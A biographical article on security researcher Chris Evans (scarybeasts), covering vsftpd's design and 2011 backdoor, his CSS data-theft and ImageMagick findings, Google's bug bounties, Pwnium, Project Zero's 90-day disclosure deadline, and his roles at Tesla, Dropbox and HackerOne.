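# Chris Evans (scarybeasts): from vsftpd, Chrome security and Project Zero to HackerOne

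## Who is Chris Evans, and how did he become a security researcher?

Chris Evans, known online as scarybeasts, is a British-born security researcher. He finds vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner did not intend, and he has written software designed to withstand them. He released vsftpd, a file-transfer server, in January 2001. By November 2008 he worked at Google, where he built the Chrome browser's security team and in 2014 founded Project Zero, a group that hunts for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. He later ran security at Tesla and Dropbox. On 8 December 2021 he was named chief information security officer and Chief Hacking Officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities and reporting them under set rules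 (HackerOne, 2021). He has since given up at least the first title, which HackerOne's leadership page lists under Alex Rice, a co-founder.

### Chemistry by degree, computers by choice

Evans grew up in the UK with an Acorn Electron, a British home computer of the 1980s. He told SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* that he tinkered with it instead of playing football, and that the manuals never explained enough to satisfy him. The worst misuse he remembers is making silly messages pop up on friends' screens in the school computer room. He studied chemistry at Oxford. He told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that about halfway through the degree he realised computers interested him more, and that he has never used the chemistry in his career.

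Security jobs were scarce then, so he worked as a software engineer by day and on the security of open-source software in his own time. Open source suited someone without credentials because, as he put it, "you don't have to ask anyone's permission". When Google was looking for security engineers, he joined and worked remotely from Bristol for about 18 months. He missed having colleagues nearby, and Google helped him move to the US. Besides Chrome, he led or worked on the security of products including Google App Engine, Spreadsheets, Picasa Web and Finance, according to a 2011 conference biography, HITB's *KEYNOTE PANELIST 5*.

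The profile *Chris Evans* on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, includes Oracle among his past employers but gives no dates, and it still lists him in his HackerOne post. The software job he held before Google may have been at Oracle, but neither SecurityWeek interview names the employer.

### How vsftpd works

An FTP server answers requests in the File Transfer Protocol, an old internet standard for moving files. A client connects, logs in with a user name and password or as "anonymous", and then sends text commands to list a directory, fetch a file or store one. Some of the server's work needs root, the administrator account with full control of a Unix system. For example, the server has to take on the identity of whoever logs in and open data connections from port 20, which Unix reserves for privileged programs.

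vsftpd's design document criticises wu-ftpd, which was rumoured to run about half of all FTP services. When a stranger logged in anonymously, wu-ftpd typically took the lazy option of serving the session from a process with full root rights, so one mistake anywhere in the code that read FTP commands could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The document cites two recent holes of this kind in wu-ftpd and another in OpenBSD's server, whose code had been heavily audited. Evans concluded that auditing will always miss something, so a program's structure should limit what a missed flaw can do. Kerr (2001) made a similar complaint in *oftpd*, a letter promoting a rival server, calling FTP "a continual source of security problems".

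vsftpd divides the work between two processes, which the operating system keeps from interfering with each other. A child process with almost no rights reads everything that arrives from the network. It runs inside a chroot jail, a setting that makes one directory look like the entire file system. A small parent process keeps the privileges and never parses FTP commands. When the child needs something privileged, it sends a request over a socket, and the parent treats every such request as if an attacker had written it. On Linux the parent also gives up most of root's powers and keeps only the ones that the session needs. Sometimes it needs none after login, and then the parent simply exits.

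vsftpd's second line of defence is its handling of text. The program is written in C, where a string sits in a fixed-size block of memory, and copying in too much overwrites whatever lies next to it. Attackers have long used this error, called a buffer overflow, to run their own instructions. According to vsftpd's *IMPLEMENTATION*, such errors happen because programmers write the same size checks over and over and eventually get one wrong. Evans wrote the checks once, in a single set of string functions, and made the rest of the program use them. C cannot really hide the memory behind those functions, so he gave its fields names beginning with "PRIVATE_HANDS_OFF". He explains in a comment at the top of *str.c*: "If you can't see the buffers, you can't handle them in a screwed way."

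He was just as wary of other people's code. Many FTP servers produced directory listings by running the Unix program `ls` with options the client chose, which exposed all of that program's code to input from strangers. Evans wrote a minimal replacement, and vsftpd's *TRUST* explains why he also avoids several complicated library functions. The one large exception is OpenSSL, the library that encrypts connections. vsftpd supports it but leaves it off by default, and Evans wrote that he had not yet decided whether its code was trustworthy.

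### One malicious request

Suppose a stranger connects and, before logging in, sends an enormous user name as an exploit, which is input designed to use a vulnerability to gain control. Ordinarily, the child process stores the name through the shared string functions, which work out the size, and the login fails.

Suppose a flaw remains and an attacker's instructions do run. In wu-ftpd they would run as root, but in vsftpd they run in the child process, under an account with hardly any rights and in a directory that should be empty. The attacker's obvious next step is to ask the parent process for help, but Evans's source file *twoprocess.c* shows that before login the parent accepts only login requests. If the child asks for a privileged socket instead, the parent stops with the error "bad request" and the session ends. If the child sends a login request, the parent checks the password itself,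 so the attacker still has to guess it.

An anonymous login would succeed if the administrator allows anonymous access. The parent process then starts a new child that can access only the public files. An attacker who took over that child too could request a change to a file's owner, but the parent only transfers files from the FTP account to root, which doesn't help the attacker.

*vsftpd 210 and ptrace sandboxing* (Evans, 2009) lists what an attacker running code in the child process can still do. The attacker can attack the operating system's kernel in the hope of becoming root, connect to machines behind the firewall or to services that listen only to the local machine, kill other processes under the same account, and waste processor time and bandwidth. In response, Evans added a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a compromised program can do. It used ptrace, a Linux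 facility for watching and controlling another process, to refuse system calls outside a fixed policy. The first version was experimental, off by default and limited to simple anonymous-only servers on 32-bit Linux. A reader pointed out that attackers had beaten such monitors by changing a call's arguments in shared memory after the check. Evans replied that vsftpd runs no parallel threads and that his policy forbids new writable shared memory.

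Later code also applies seccomp, a Linux kernel filter for system calls, before the child process handles its first command. An optional setting starts the child in a separate network environment, which cuts off its route to internal machines.

The strongest claims for vsftpd's security come from Evans himself. Its home page promotes its coding techniques as having made buffer overflows "a solved problem", but his beta announcement, as reproduced in Linux Today's *Call For Testers*, was more careful and said that "very secure" was no guarantee. In January 2001, Jacobowitz (2001) wrote on a Debian mailing list that vsftpd was probably the most reliable FTP server available, even though Evans had not finished the auditing he planned. In *vsftpd-1.0.0*, the release announcement he sent from an Oxford address that November, Evans (2001) reported that Red Hat had used it to serve 15,000 simultaneous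 users across its machines. By June 2004, his list of sites running vsftpd included the download servers of Debian, FreeBSD, GNU and the Linux kernel. These are demanding users, but their choice is better evidence of vsftpd's speed and their trust in it than of its security.

### The backdoored download of 2011

On 3 July 2011 Evans reported on his blog, in *Alert* (2011), that someone had replaced the vsftpd 2.3.4 download on his master site with a copy containing a backdoor. Mathias Kresin had noticed it first. Typing a smiley, `:)`, in the user name triggered the hidden code. Evans called it a "callback shell", meaning that the server would connect out to the attacker, but according to LinuxSecurity's *Vsftpd 2.3.4 Security Alert*, the server opened port 6200 and gave a command shell to whoever connected.

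The file's signature exposed the swap. Evans signs each release with a private key, and users with the matching public key can check that the file is the one he signed. The intruder could overwrite the file but could not produce a valid signature, so the check returned "BAD signature". Evans told users to check their copies and moved most of the site, with a clean download, to a host he trusted more. He noticed that the intruder had not tried to disguise the code or find out who had installed it, and guessed that it might have been a prank.

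It is less certain how long the bad copy was online. HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, wanted to believe it was there for only one to three days, but he doubted this because a mirror site in Namibia held a bad copy dated February (Openwall, 2011). Openwall's Solar Designer instead used the time stamp on the mirror's directory and estimated that the swap happened between 30 June and 1 July. Moore (2011) accepted that estimate in *Re: vsftpd download backdoored*.

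None of vsftpd's defences could have stopped this, because they were designed to stop network attacks on a program compiled from Evans's own source code. Someone who can edit the source before users compile it can put hostile code in either the parent or the child process, so separating the two doesn't help. The signature protected only users who checked it.

### Reading someone else's inbox through a style sheet

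Evans was meanwhile looking for security flaws in other people's software, including web browsers. A browser must stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, but it lets any page load style sheets, the files that set fonts and colours, from any site. In August 2008, *Cross-domain leaks of site logins* (Evans, 2008) showed that this could leak a little information. A hostile page could load MySpace as though it were a style sheet and read one margin setting, which was 3 pixels if the visitor had logged in to MySpace and 0 if not.

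A year later he had a way to steal text. His report of 28 September 2009 to the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari and at that time Chrome, used Yahoo Mail as its example. Evans (2009), in *Lax CSS parsing leads to limited cross-domain theft*, sets out the steps:

1. The attacker emails the victim with the subject `');}`, which is the end of a style rule.
2. Other mail arrives.
3. The attacker sends a second email, whose subject begins a style rule and opens a web address for a background image.
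4. The victim visits the attacker's page, which tells the browser to load the victim's inbox as a style sheet.

The browser sent the victim's login cookies with that request, so Yahoo returned the real inbox. Browsers skipped anything in a style sheet that they did not understand, so they ignored the surrounding page and found the rule. Everything between the two subject lines became part of the image's address. A script on the attacker's page could read that address, and even without a script, the browser would send it to the attacker's server when it tried to fetch the image. The trick failed if there was a line break between the two subject lines, and quotation marks could also interfere.

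Fixing the flaw took longer than finding it. Evans considered withholding cookies when a page loads another site's style sheet, but feared that this would break too many sites. He collected data from 500,000 web addresses, then proposed that a browser reject a style sheet only if it came from another site, carried the wrong file-type label and did not begin with valid style code. The rule changed the appearance of only one site in his sample. In *Cross-domain data theft using CSS*, the Firefox bug report that Lucas Adamski had opened, a Mozilla reviewer still objected that such guesswork makes the web harder for authors and new browser makers to understand. WebKit took Evans's patch on 4 January 2010, days after he had published the flaw. Mozilla fixed Firefox in July, when its *Cross-domain data theft using CSS* (2010) credited him with the report and rated the impact moderate.

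Internet Explorer was more vulnerable than other browsers. In August Evans wrote that it ignored the rules on line breaks and quotation marks that limited the attack elsewhere, and that a fully updated Internet Explorer 8 was still open to it. *IE8 CSS-based forced tweeting* (Evans, 2010) explains his demonstration against Twitter, which needed only a tweet containing the start of a style rule. Internet Explorer read the rest of the page as part of that rule, including the secret token Twitter used to recognise genuine requests. A hostile page could then use the token to post tweets as the visitor. On why he had released a zero-day, Evans answered that the term applies only to flaws unknown to the maker, a narrower sense than the usual one, and that this was a "500+ day".

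Evans learned in 2010 that a Japanese blog had described the bug before him, in 2008, so Adamski (2010), in *Recent changes to mitigate cross-site data theft via CSS*, wrote that Evans had "rediscovered" it. Huang, Weinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting browsers from cross-origin CSS attacks*, showed that the attacks worked in any browser, even with scripts turned off, and proposed a defence within the browser. Evans is the third of the paper's four authors, but he wrote that he had contributed little beyond review and that the credit belonged to Lin-Shung Huang, Zack Weinberg and Collin Jackson. Weinberg also worked on the Firefox fix.

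## What did he build at Google?

Google released Chrome in September 2008. Evans built its security team, which his speaker biography on InfoconDB, an archive of conference talks, calls an "unruly bunch". A browser is harder to protect than an FTP server because it runs code from every site its user visits.

Chrome's main defence resembles the split between two processes in vsftpd. A renderer process turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. This is the riskiest job because a hostile site can send the renderer anything, so Chrome runs it in a sandbox where it cannot freely open the user's files or install programs. A separate browser process keeps those powers and handles the renderer's requests. An attacker who takes over the renderer therefore needs a second flaw to take over the computer, perhaps in the code that handles those requests or in the operating system.

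*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found far more critical vulnerabilities in Firefox than in Chrome and attributed this to the browsers' different architectures. Firefox had no sandbox comparable to Chrome's at the time.

### Paying strangers for bugs

On 28 January 2010 Evans announced that Google would pay outsiders for vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project from which it builds Chrome. The base reward was $500, but a particularly severe or clever bug could earn $1,337, which is hacker spelling for "leet", or elite. Under the rules in the Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010), only the first person to report a bug could collect the reward. Flaws in shared components such as the WebKit engine could qualify, but flaws in the operating system or in other companies' plug-ins did not. Evans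 sat on the five-person panel that chose the winners.

That July Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, raised its bounty from $500 to $3,000. Goodin (2010) reported in *Google Chrome bug bounty ups Mozilla's ante* that Google raised its bounty to $3,133.70 two days later. In *Celebrating Six Months of Chromium Security Rewards*, Evans (2010) gave a technical reason for the increase: the sandbox made critical bugs harder to find. He added that researchers rarely needed to write a working exploit, because evidence that a bug corrupted memory was usually enough. Bugs reported through a broker were unlikely to earn a reward, partly because Google couldn't know who else had the details.

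On 1 November 2010 Evans and four colleagues extended the offer to Google's websites, including YouTube and Blogger. This was a bigger step because people can attack a browser on their own computer without touching anyone else's data, while Google's servers hold other people's mail. The rules in Google's *Quick update on our vulnerability reward program* (2010) therefore required researchers to attack only their own accounts or test accounts, and not to flood the servers with traffic. They also excluded tricking staff, physical attacks and attacks on Google's corporate network. Rewards again ran from $500 to $3,133.70, and Google offered to match any reward a researcher gave to charity.

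One commenter on Google's *Rewarding web application security research* (2010) called the top reward "pathetic" and said that brokers paid more. Another predicted that good bug hunters would take offence at being offered money and stay away. Evans replied that those who didn't want the money could give it to charity.

The early results contradicted the second commenter. Most of the team had guessed that they would get about 10 valid reports in the first week, and they got 43. By February 2012, more than 200 people had reported over 1,100 genuine problems, and Google had paid more than $410,000 for 730 of them, according to *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* (Mein, 2012). Most of the initial reporters had never sent Google a bug before. Roughly half of the rewarded bugs were in software from about 50 companies that Google had bought, which suggests that the bounty was especially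 useful for code that its own engineers hadn't written.

Facebook soon had a similar surprise. Alex Rice, who worked on security there before co-founding HackerOne, had hired outside firms to run 52 security tests in a year, and they found about 80 vulnerabilities. He told Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that he had lunch with Evans to hear how Google's programme was going and then launched a bug bounty on a Friday. By Monday morning Facebook had about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities.

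### How new were Google's bounties?

Evans told Intelligent CISO's *Go Phish* that his most memorable achievement was his work "to pioneer the modern Bug Bounty Program". The word "modern" matters because companies had paid for bugs long before. In October 1995 the browser company Netscape offered $1,000 for severe security bugs in test versions of Navigator 2.0. This contest ended when the finished browser shipped, and people who found lesser bugs could win a mug or a polo shirt, according to the rules quoted in *Bugs Bounty* (1995), a sarcastic post to the Cypherpunks mailing list. In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation started a lasting programme that paid $500 for each critical bug, as announced in Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004). Brokers were buying bugs too, and Fisher (2021), in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*,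 interviewed people who had worked for two of them, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative.

Evans credited Mozilla in his launch post. He told Decipher that Google's talks on its bounties always started the history in 1981 with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who sent cheques to readers who found errors in his books.

The clearest novelty was paying for bugs in websites. Google (2012) described its web bounty as "possibly the first permanent program of its kind for web properties", and Evans makes a similar claim. He also thinks Google treated hackers differently by letting them talk directly to engineers and other hackers, while some companies let them speak only to a department that sorts reports. Google credited them in Chrome's release notes and paid bonuses for a good write-up, an analysis of how an attacker could exploit the bug, or a patch.

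He also told Decipher that Google placed no restrictions on publication and never used money to buy silence. The original rules were a little stricter. Researchers could publish once Google had fixed a bug, but under the web programme they usually lost the reward if they told anyone else before then.

In 2008 a Microsoft executive said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who worked at Microsoft and was trying to persuade it to start a bounty, told Lawfare that Google's bounty and Chrome's growing market share pushed the company to consider the idea more seriously. At Google, Evans also paid for flaws in Windows when exploits against Chrome relied on them, in one case $5,000. Moussouris told Decipher that he showed her this just as she returned from maternity leave, and that she could hardly believe it. She later used his example to get $100,000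 from Microsoft for the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme that both of them advised.

### Pwnium

An ordinary bounty report describes one bug, but attackers often need several. In 2012 Google decided to pay for complete attacks. It had planned to sponsor Pwn2Own, a hacking contest at the CanSecWest conference, but withdrew when it learned that contestants could win without telling software makers about every bug they had used. Evans and his colleague Justin Schuh announced a rival contest in Chromium Blog's *Pwnium* (2012). Entrants had to take lasting control of a Windows 7 user's account through Chrome and hand over the whole exploit. Google offered $60,000 if every bug was in Chrome, $40,000 if at least one was, and $20,000 if none were, up to a total of $1 million.

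Google paid $60,000 for each of two winning entries that March. The hacker Pinkie Pie chained six bugs together, and Sergey Glazunov used at least 14, according to the Pwnie Awards' *Pinkie Pie’s Pwnium Exploit*. Evans and McCoy (2012) wrote in *Pwnium* that Chrome's automatic updates protected users less than 24 hours after each report, and that the team studied the exploits and added further defences.

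Pinkie Pie won another $60,000 at a second contest in October. Because of Chrome's sandbox, the attack needed two bugs. The first, in how WebKit handled a type of image, gave control of the renderer. The second, in the code that passes messages between processes, let the attack escape the sandbox. The Chromium Blog (2012) reported that Google began sending users a fix within 10 hours of the contest's end.

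By then the number of ordinary bug reports about Chrome was falling. Evans told Lemos (2012), in *Google Boosts Bug Bounties as Fewer Chrome Flaws Found*, that the best bug finders were all reporting fewer and mostly agreed that bugs had become harder to find. Lemos raised the possibility that researchers had lost interest or were selling to brokers, who could pass exploits on to governments. Evans rejected both explanations. His best evidence was that Google's own bug-hunting computers were also finding fewer bugs, even after Google expanded the system to thousands of processor cores. Neither explanation could account for that drop. Still, a drop like this may only mean that people and machines have already found the bugs that their current methods can find.

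Google responded in August 2013 by raising rewards of $1,000 for Chromium bugs to as much as $5,000. In *Security rewards at Google*, Evans and Mein (2013), who signed themselves "Masters of Coin", wrote that Google had so far paid over $2 million for more than 2,000 reports, split about equally between the browser and the websites.

The money was probably well spent. Finifter and colleagues' study, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*, found that over three years Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties (roughly $1,160 each) and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190 (roughly $3,000 each). The researchers judged that both programmes compared well with the cost of hiring full-time staff. But most of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and listed in its advisories were found outside the bounty programme, which accounted for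 only 28% of them.

### Project Zero

Bounties improved Google's own products, but Google also depended on other companies' software. In 2009 spies linked to the Chinese government broke into Google through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. Hackett (2017), in *Google’s Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone*, traces Project Zero to that attack, after which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin asked why the company's security should depend on others. Evans gave Hackett a different but compatible account of the project's origins, citing "years of thoughtful lunchtime conversations" and watching attacks evolve.

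Evans introduced Project Zero on 15 July 2014 in a post signed "Researcher Herder". Some Google employees already looked for flaws in other companies' software part-time, and this had helped uncover Heartbleed, a hole in OpenSSL, the encryption library that Evans had been reluctant to trust in vsftpd. Project Zero would do such work full-time. Its aim, Evans wrote, was to "significantly reduce the number of people harmed by targeted attacks", such as those on human rights activists. The team could examine any software that many people relied on. It would report each vulnerability only to the software's maker and record it in a database. Once the report became public, usually after a fix, anyone could read the entry and see how long the company had taken to fix the flaw.

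Project Zero was also meant to compete for talent with governments and brokers, who pay well for vulnerabilities they can keep secret. Evans wanted to draw the best attackers into public research. He recruited Ian Beer, who specialised in Apple's software, Ben Hawkes, who had found flaws in Flash and Microsoft Office, and Tavis Ormandy, who had a history of public fights with Microsoft. George Hotz, who had won $150,000 earlier that year for breaking into Chrome, came as an intern. Evans led the team for about a year before leaving for Tesla, and Hawkes later took over. By 2017, Hackett reported, the team had found and helped fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Google benefited because safer users see more of its advertising and because flaws in other companies' code can crash Google's own products.

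### The 90-day deadline

When Evans announced Project Zero, he promised to work with makers to get fixes out "in a reasonable time". In practice, the team set a disclosure deadline, giving makers 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it published the details, or seven days if attackers were already using the flaw.

Evans had supported deadlines for years. In July 2010, in *Fixing responsible disclosure*, he complained that the usual practice let companies leave known critical flaws open for months or years, and he proposed a 60-day limit for fixing them. That October he published a flaw in Internet Explorer that he had reported to Microsoft in 2008 and that was still open. By contrast, he wrote that the fix for one critical bug he had found in Chromium reached users' computers in about six days.

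The argument over deadlines depends largely on whether attackers already know about a flaw. Publishing it before there is a fix helps them attack if they don't know about it, but if they do, silence protects only the maker's reputation. Usually nobody can tell, but there is some evidence that researchers often find the same flaws. Pedram Amini, who helped found two of the early bug-buying programmes, told Fisher that three people in different parts of the world had once sent in the same bug at around the same time.

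James Forshaw of Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft on 30 September 2014. The flaw let someone who could already run programs on a computer gain an administrator's powers. Project Zero's 90-day deadline passed on 29 December without a fix, and its database automatically published the report, along with code that demonstrated the attack. A second Windows flaw, reported on 13 October, became public in the same way on 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft's next monthly updates.

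Microsoft had asked Google to wait those two days. Chris Betz, who ran its security response centre, wrote that Google's decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. Google defended the deadline, saying it gave makers a fair amount of time and respected users' right to know what risks they faced. An analyst, Pete Lindstrom, told eWeek that Google should fix its own problems first. His objection is weak because a flaw in Windows is just as dangerous whoever finds it. Betz had the better point, because a fix was only two days away and waiting would have done users very little harm.

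Google largely accepted this in February 2015. It moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day, and added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers who had already scheduled a fix. Under the new rules, the second Windows flaw would have stayed private until Microsoft's update. The first would still have become public before the fix, because Microsoft fixed it on 13 January, 15 days after the deadline. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install it.

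Moussouris, by then running her own consultancy, told Hackett it was good that Project Zero had such explicit rules, because many organisations had none. The 90-day deadline was not especially harsh. CERT/CC, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, allowed only 45 days, though it was more willing to make exceptions.

### Making Flash harder to exploit

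Project Zero also tried to make whole types of attack harder. In 2015, many exploits against Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and games, used the same method. A Flash program can keep numbers in a list called a Vector, and Flash stored the list's length in memory right beside the numbers. The attacker used a bug to overwrite that length with a huge value. Flash then treated most of its memory as part of the list, so the attacker's script could read and change almost anything there.

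Evans and his colleague Mark Brand worked with Adobe on defences that reached users in July 2015. One moved these lists of numbers to a separate region of memory, where an overflow in some other object was less likely to reach them. Adobe also made Flash keep a second, disguised copy of each length, computed with a secret number. If an attacker changed the length without knowing the secret, the two would not match and Flash would stop. In August, Evans published three ways around this check, along with a fix for the design.

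## What did he do after Google, and what does he believe about hackers?

In August 2015, Evans announced that he would soon lead the security team at the carmaker Tesla. According to Electrek, the researchers Kevin Mahaffey and Marc Rogers had revealed a day earlier how they hacked a Tesla Model S. They had pulled off the dashboard, connected a laptop and started the car with a software command. They had also planted a program that let them shut down the motor remotely. Tesla had already sent its cars a fix.

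At Tesla, Evans was responsible for vehicle software, network security, infrastructure security and corporate IT security, according to his RSA Conference biography. He seems to have left around the end of 2016. *GStreamer and the state of Linux desktop security* (Böck, 2016) described him as working for Tesla on 7 December 2016, but the listing for *Navigating Cybersecurity in the Connected-Car Revolution*, a panel at the 2017 RSA Conference, describes him as "Unaffiliated, Formerly with Tesla". Marten Mickos, the chief executive of HackerOne, was also on the panel, and HackerOne later hired Evans.

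### An 18-byte picture

Evans kept publishing vulnerabilities on his blog. In late 2016 he showed that a web page could attack some Linux desktops through a media file. Chrome saved the file without the user's confirmation, and a desktop search tool then opened it with GStreamer, a media library with exploitable flaws.

His best-known find of 2017 was in ImageMagick, a free program for reading and converting images. Yahoo Mail used it to make previews of attached pictures. In *bleed continues* (2017), Evans explained how a tiny file could make Yahoo's server send him parts of other people's pictures:

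1. He emailed himself an 18-byte file in RLE, an obscure image format. The file's first bytes described a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high.
2. He clicked on the attachment. ImageMagick set aside about four megabytes of memory for the picture but did not clear it, so the block still held whatever the program had last stored there.
3. Normally, ImageMagick would fill the block with a background colour or draw over it. This file asked for no background, and its only drawing instruction was to stop.
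4. ImageMagick treated the leftover data as the finished picture, and Yahoo sent it to Evans's browser as a JPEG.

One preview contained a capital A in a black circle. When another seemed to show part of a human face, Evans stopped, destroyed the files and reported the flaw.

Other people's pictures were in that memory because Yahoo apparently handled many users' images in one long-running process. Dropbox and Box also used ImageMagick, but they seem to have started a new process for each image, so an attacker would mostly get back their own data. A sandbox would have made little difference, because the attacker didn't take over the process and the server returned the data as an ordinary preview. The attack also didn't cause a crash that might have alerted Yahoo.

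Evans found a second way in, through a flaw that ImageMagick's developers had fixed more than two years earlier. A 40-byte file described a picture that needed 8,192 bytes of data but supplied only eight, so ImageMagick kept reading into neighbouring memory. JPEG compression normally blurs such data, but because this picture was pure black and white, Evans could still tell the pixels apart and rebuild the original bytes. They included login secrets and a link to a mail attachment with its access token.

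Yahoo paid $14,000 for the two reports, which Evans calculated as $778 per byte of the first file. He gave the money to charity, and Yahoo matched it. He called Yahoo's response one of the best he had seen. The company gives itself 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and it beat that deadline by abandoning ImageMagick. Before the reports, though, Yahoo had been running an old version with publicly known holes and had left obscure formats like RLE switched on.

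The first flaw also raised the question of who should publicize a fix. The same mistake had been fixed in GraphicsMagick, a closely related program, in March 2016, but it was still in ImageMagick a year later. Evans thought a researcher must tell the maintainers but need not contact every company that uses the code. He thought the maintainers should announce security fixes in one well-known place, and companies should watch for the announcements and act on them. He admitted this was probably harder than it sounded.

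### Dropbox and the promise not to sue

Dropbox paid Evans $343 for the milder form of the leak. It also invited him to its headquarters for chai and a chat with the engineer who had written the sandbox for that part of its system. He told this story in *excited to join dropbox* (September 2017) as evidence of the company's warmth. The post announced that he had ended "a fun period of semi-retirement" to become Head of Security, and that he had already been there for a little while. CyberScoop still quoted him under that title in March 2018. He had left by December 2021, but the exact date is unclear.

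In *Protecting Security Researchers* (21 March 2018), Evans announced new rules for outsiders who look for flaws in Dropbox. He credited the company's legal and security teams with the work. He wrote that companies had threatened such people for decades, sometimes with vague laws. Two of these laws are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

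Dropbox promised not to take legal action over research that followed its policy, even if the researcher broke a rule by accident. It also declared such research "authorized" under the CFAA, which weakens any claim that the researcher broke in. If somebody else sued, Dropbox would make clear that the researcher had followed the policy. In return, it asked for reasonable time to fix a flaw before publication, but it did not require approval of what researchers published. Other companies could copy the text freely, and Dropbox said it would think less of suppliers that had no such policy.

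Boing Boing's *Dropbox has some genuinely great security reporting guidelines, but reserves the right* (2018) welcomed most of this but objected that Dropbox could still use both laws against anyone who ignored its rules. It called for a promise never to use them to punish people for disclosing flaws. The objection is fair, because Dropbox could have made that promise and still kept the right to sue someone who stole customers' files. The policy was already fairly close to this, since it allowed publication after a reasonable time, but a company and a researcher can easily disagree about what is reasonable.

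### A seat for hackers at HackerOne

In *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne*, Darrow (2015) describes HackerOne as a middleman between hackers and organisations that want flaws in their software fixed. It gives its customers access to a large community of hackers who look for weaknesses and report them. In 2021 those customers included Google, Microsoft, Dropbox and the US Department of Defense.

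HackerOne announced on 8 December 2021 that it had appointed Evans to two jobs. As CISO, he was responsible for the company's own security and reported directly to the chief executive. As Chief Hacking Officer, a new post, he represented hackers in executive discussions, advised customers on how to work with them and was responsible for developing the next generation of hackers.

Evans gave Silicon Republic an example of how HackerOne uses its community. When news broke of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, hackers sent in thousands of valid reports of systems that had it. HackerOne put its customers in touch with the hackers who were finding the most. He believed this had prevented breaches but gave no specific cases.

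He no longer appears to hold either post. HackerOne's leadership page lists Alex Rice as CISO and does not include Evans or a Chief Hacking Officer. The list probably dates from between 10 December 2025 and 26 August 2026. It includes two executives whose hiring Hipolito (2025) reported on the first date in *HackerOne hires new leaders to drive AI security push*, but not the Chief People Officer whom HackerOne (2026) appointed on the second. The Org still lists Evans in both jobs, but the company's own page is better evidence than an undated profile in an outside directory. Evans may have left both posts well before the page changed, and he could still work for HackerOne in a less senior role.

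### Bankers and hackers

Evans defines a hacker as "someone who uses creativity to overcome constraints or limitations", which includes someone with a clever trick for running a household. He dislikes the phrase "ethical hacker", and told SecurityWeek that people who want help with their retirement savings look for a banker, not an "ethical banker". Bankers who steal are called criminals, and he thinks the same word is enough for people who steal with a computer.

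He doesn't always follow his own advice. In HackerOne's announcement he praised companies that "embrace ethical hackers", and he also used the word "ethical" with Silicon Republic. The comparison with banks is imperfect too, because regulators license banks, which gives customers some assurance in advance, whereas anyone can claim to be a hacker. A company about to let strangers test its systems therefore has some reason to ask whether they are ethical.

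Evans also believes that most hackers do good. He argues that hackers, like people in most lines of work, use their skills productively. He adds that a curious teenager in the 1990s had few legitimate ways to use such skills, while today's bug bounties offer both a challenge and an income. His view is plausible, but he offers no figures, and it is partly true by definition because he doesn't count a thief with a computer as a hacker. It is harder to tell whether most people with hacking skills are honest. Bounty data can't show this because it covers only the people who send in reports.

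HackerOne had an obvious interest in all this, because its business depends on companies trusting hackers enough to invite them in. Some of what Evans said there sounds like a sales pitch. He told Silicon Republic that companies which don't work with hackers are increasingly seen as "lagging behind". But he held these opinions before he joined HackerOne, and at Google and Dropbox he had been on the side that paid the bounties.

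Evans did come to claim more for outside help. At Dropbox, he described the bounty in *Security at scale* (Evans, 2018) as an addition to several paid outside tests a year and an internal team that attacked the company's systems every day. On joining HackerOne, he called outside researchers "the only way to outpace the cybercriminals". His earlier view is more convincing, because Yahoo had a good bounty programme, yet a routine software update would have closed one of the two holes he found there.

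### What the law should ask

Evans thinks legislators wrote the computer-misuse laws too early, before anyone knew how many people would learn to hack or that most of them would mean well. The CFAA and Britain's Computer Misuse Act gave too little weight to intent. He wants the law to take into account what a hacker was trying to do, as it does with other offences. He thinks the US is a little ahead of most countries because the Justice Department's updated guidance on when to bring CFAA charges is "very clearly intent-based".

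SecurityWeek described the guidance's limits in the same interview. It advises prosecutors but doesn't change the law, so a company can still sue a hacker who acted in good faith. The company would probably lose, but defending the case could cost the hacker a lot of money, and that risk discourages others. A promise like Dropbox's addresses this problem, but only for claims by the company that makes it. A bug bounty helps similarly, because the company has invited the hacker to test its systems, and following its rules is evidence of good faith.

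Intent can also be hard to prove, because someone who wants to demonstrate a leak and someone who wants to exploit it may begin the same way. The best clue is often what they do next. In the Yahoo case, for example, Evans stopped when he saw a face, deleted what he had and told the company.

### Running a security team

Evans says the best CISOs he knows "have at least a hint of hacker about them". He explained to SecurityWeek that a CISO never has enough staff to investigate everything, so the hard part is working out which problems could cause trouble now. He thinks someone who understands how people, processes and technology fail can make that choice better. He accepts that a CISO can work through a list of good practices instead, but thinks the list is a worse guide to what should come first.

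His writing at Dropbox shows the same impatience with checklists. He recalled dry board meetings where he was asked whether the company got an annual penetration test (a paid attempt to break into its systems), as though a yes were all that mattered. He was equally unimpressed by security training held once a year and then forgotten. Dropbox had such training, but he wrote that a continuing relationship between the security team and other employees had helped catch many attacks and internal problems early.

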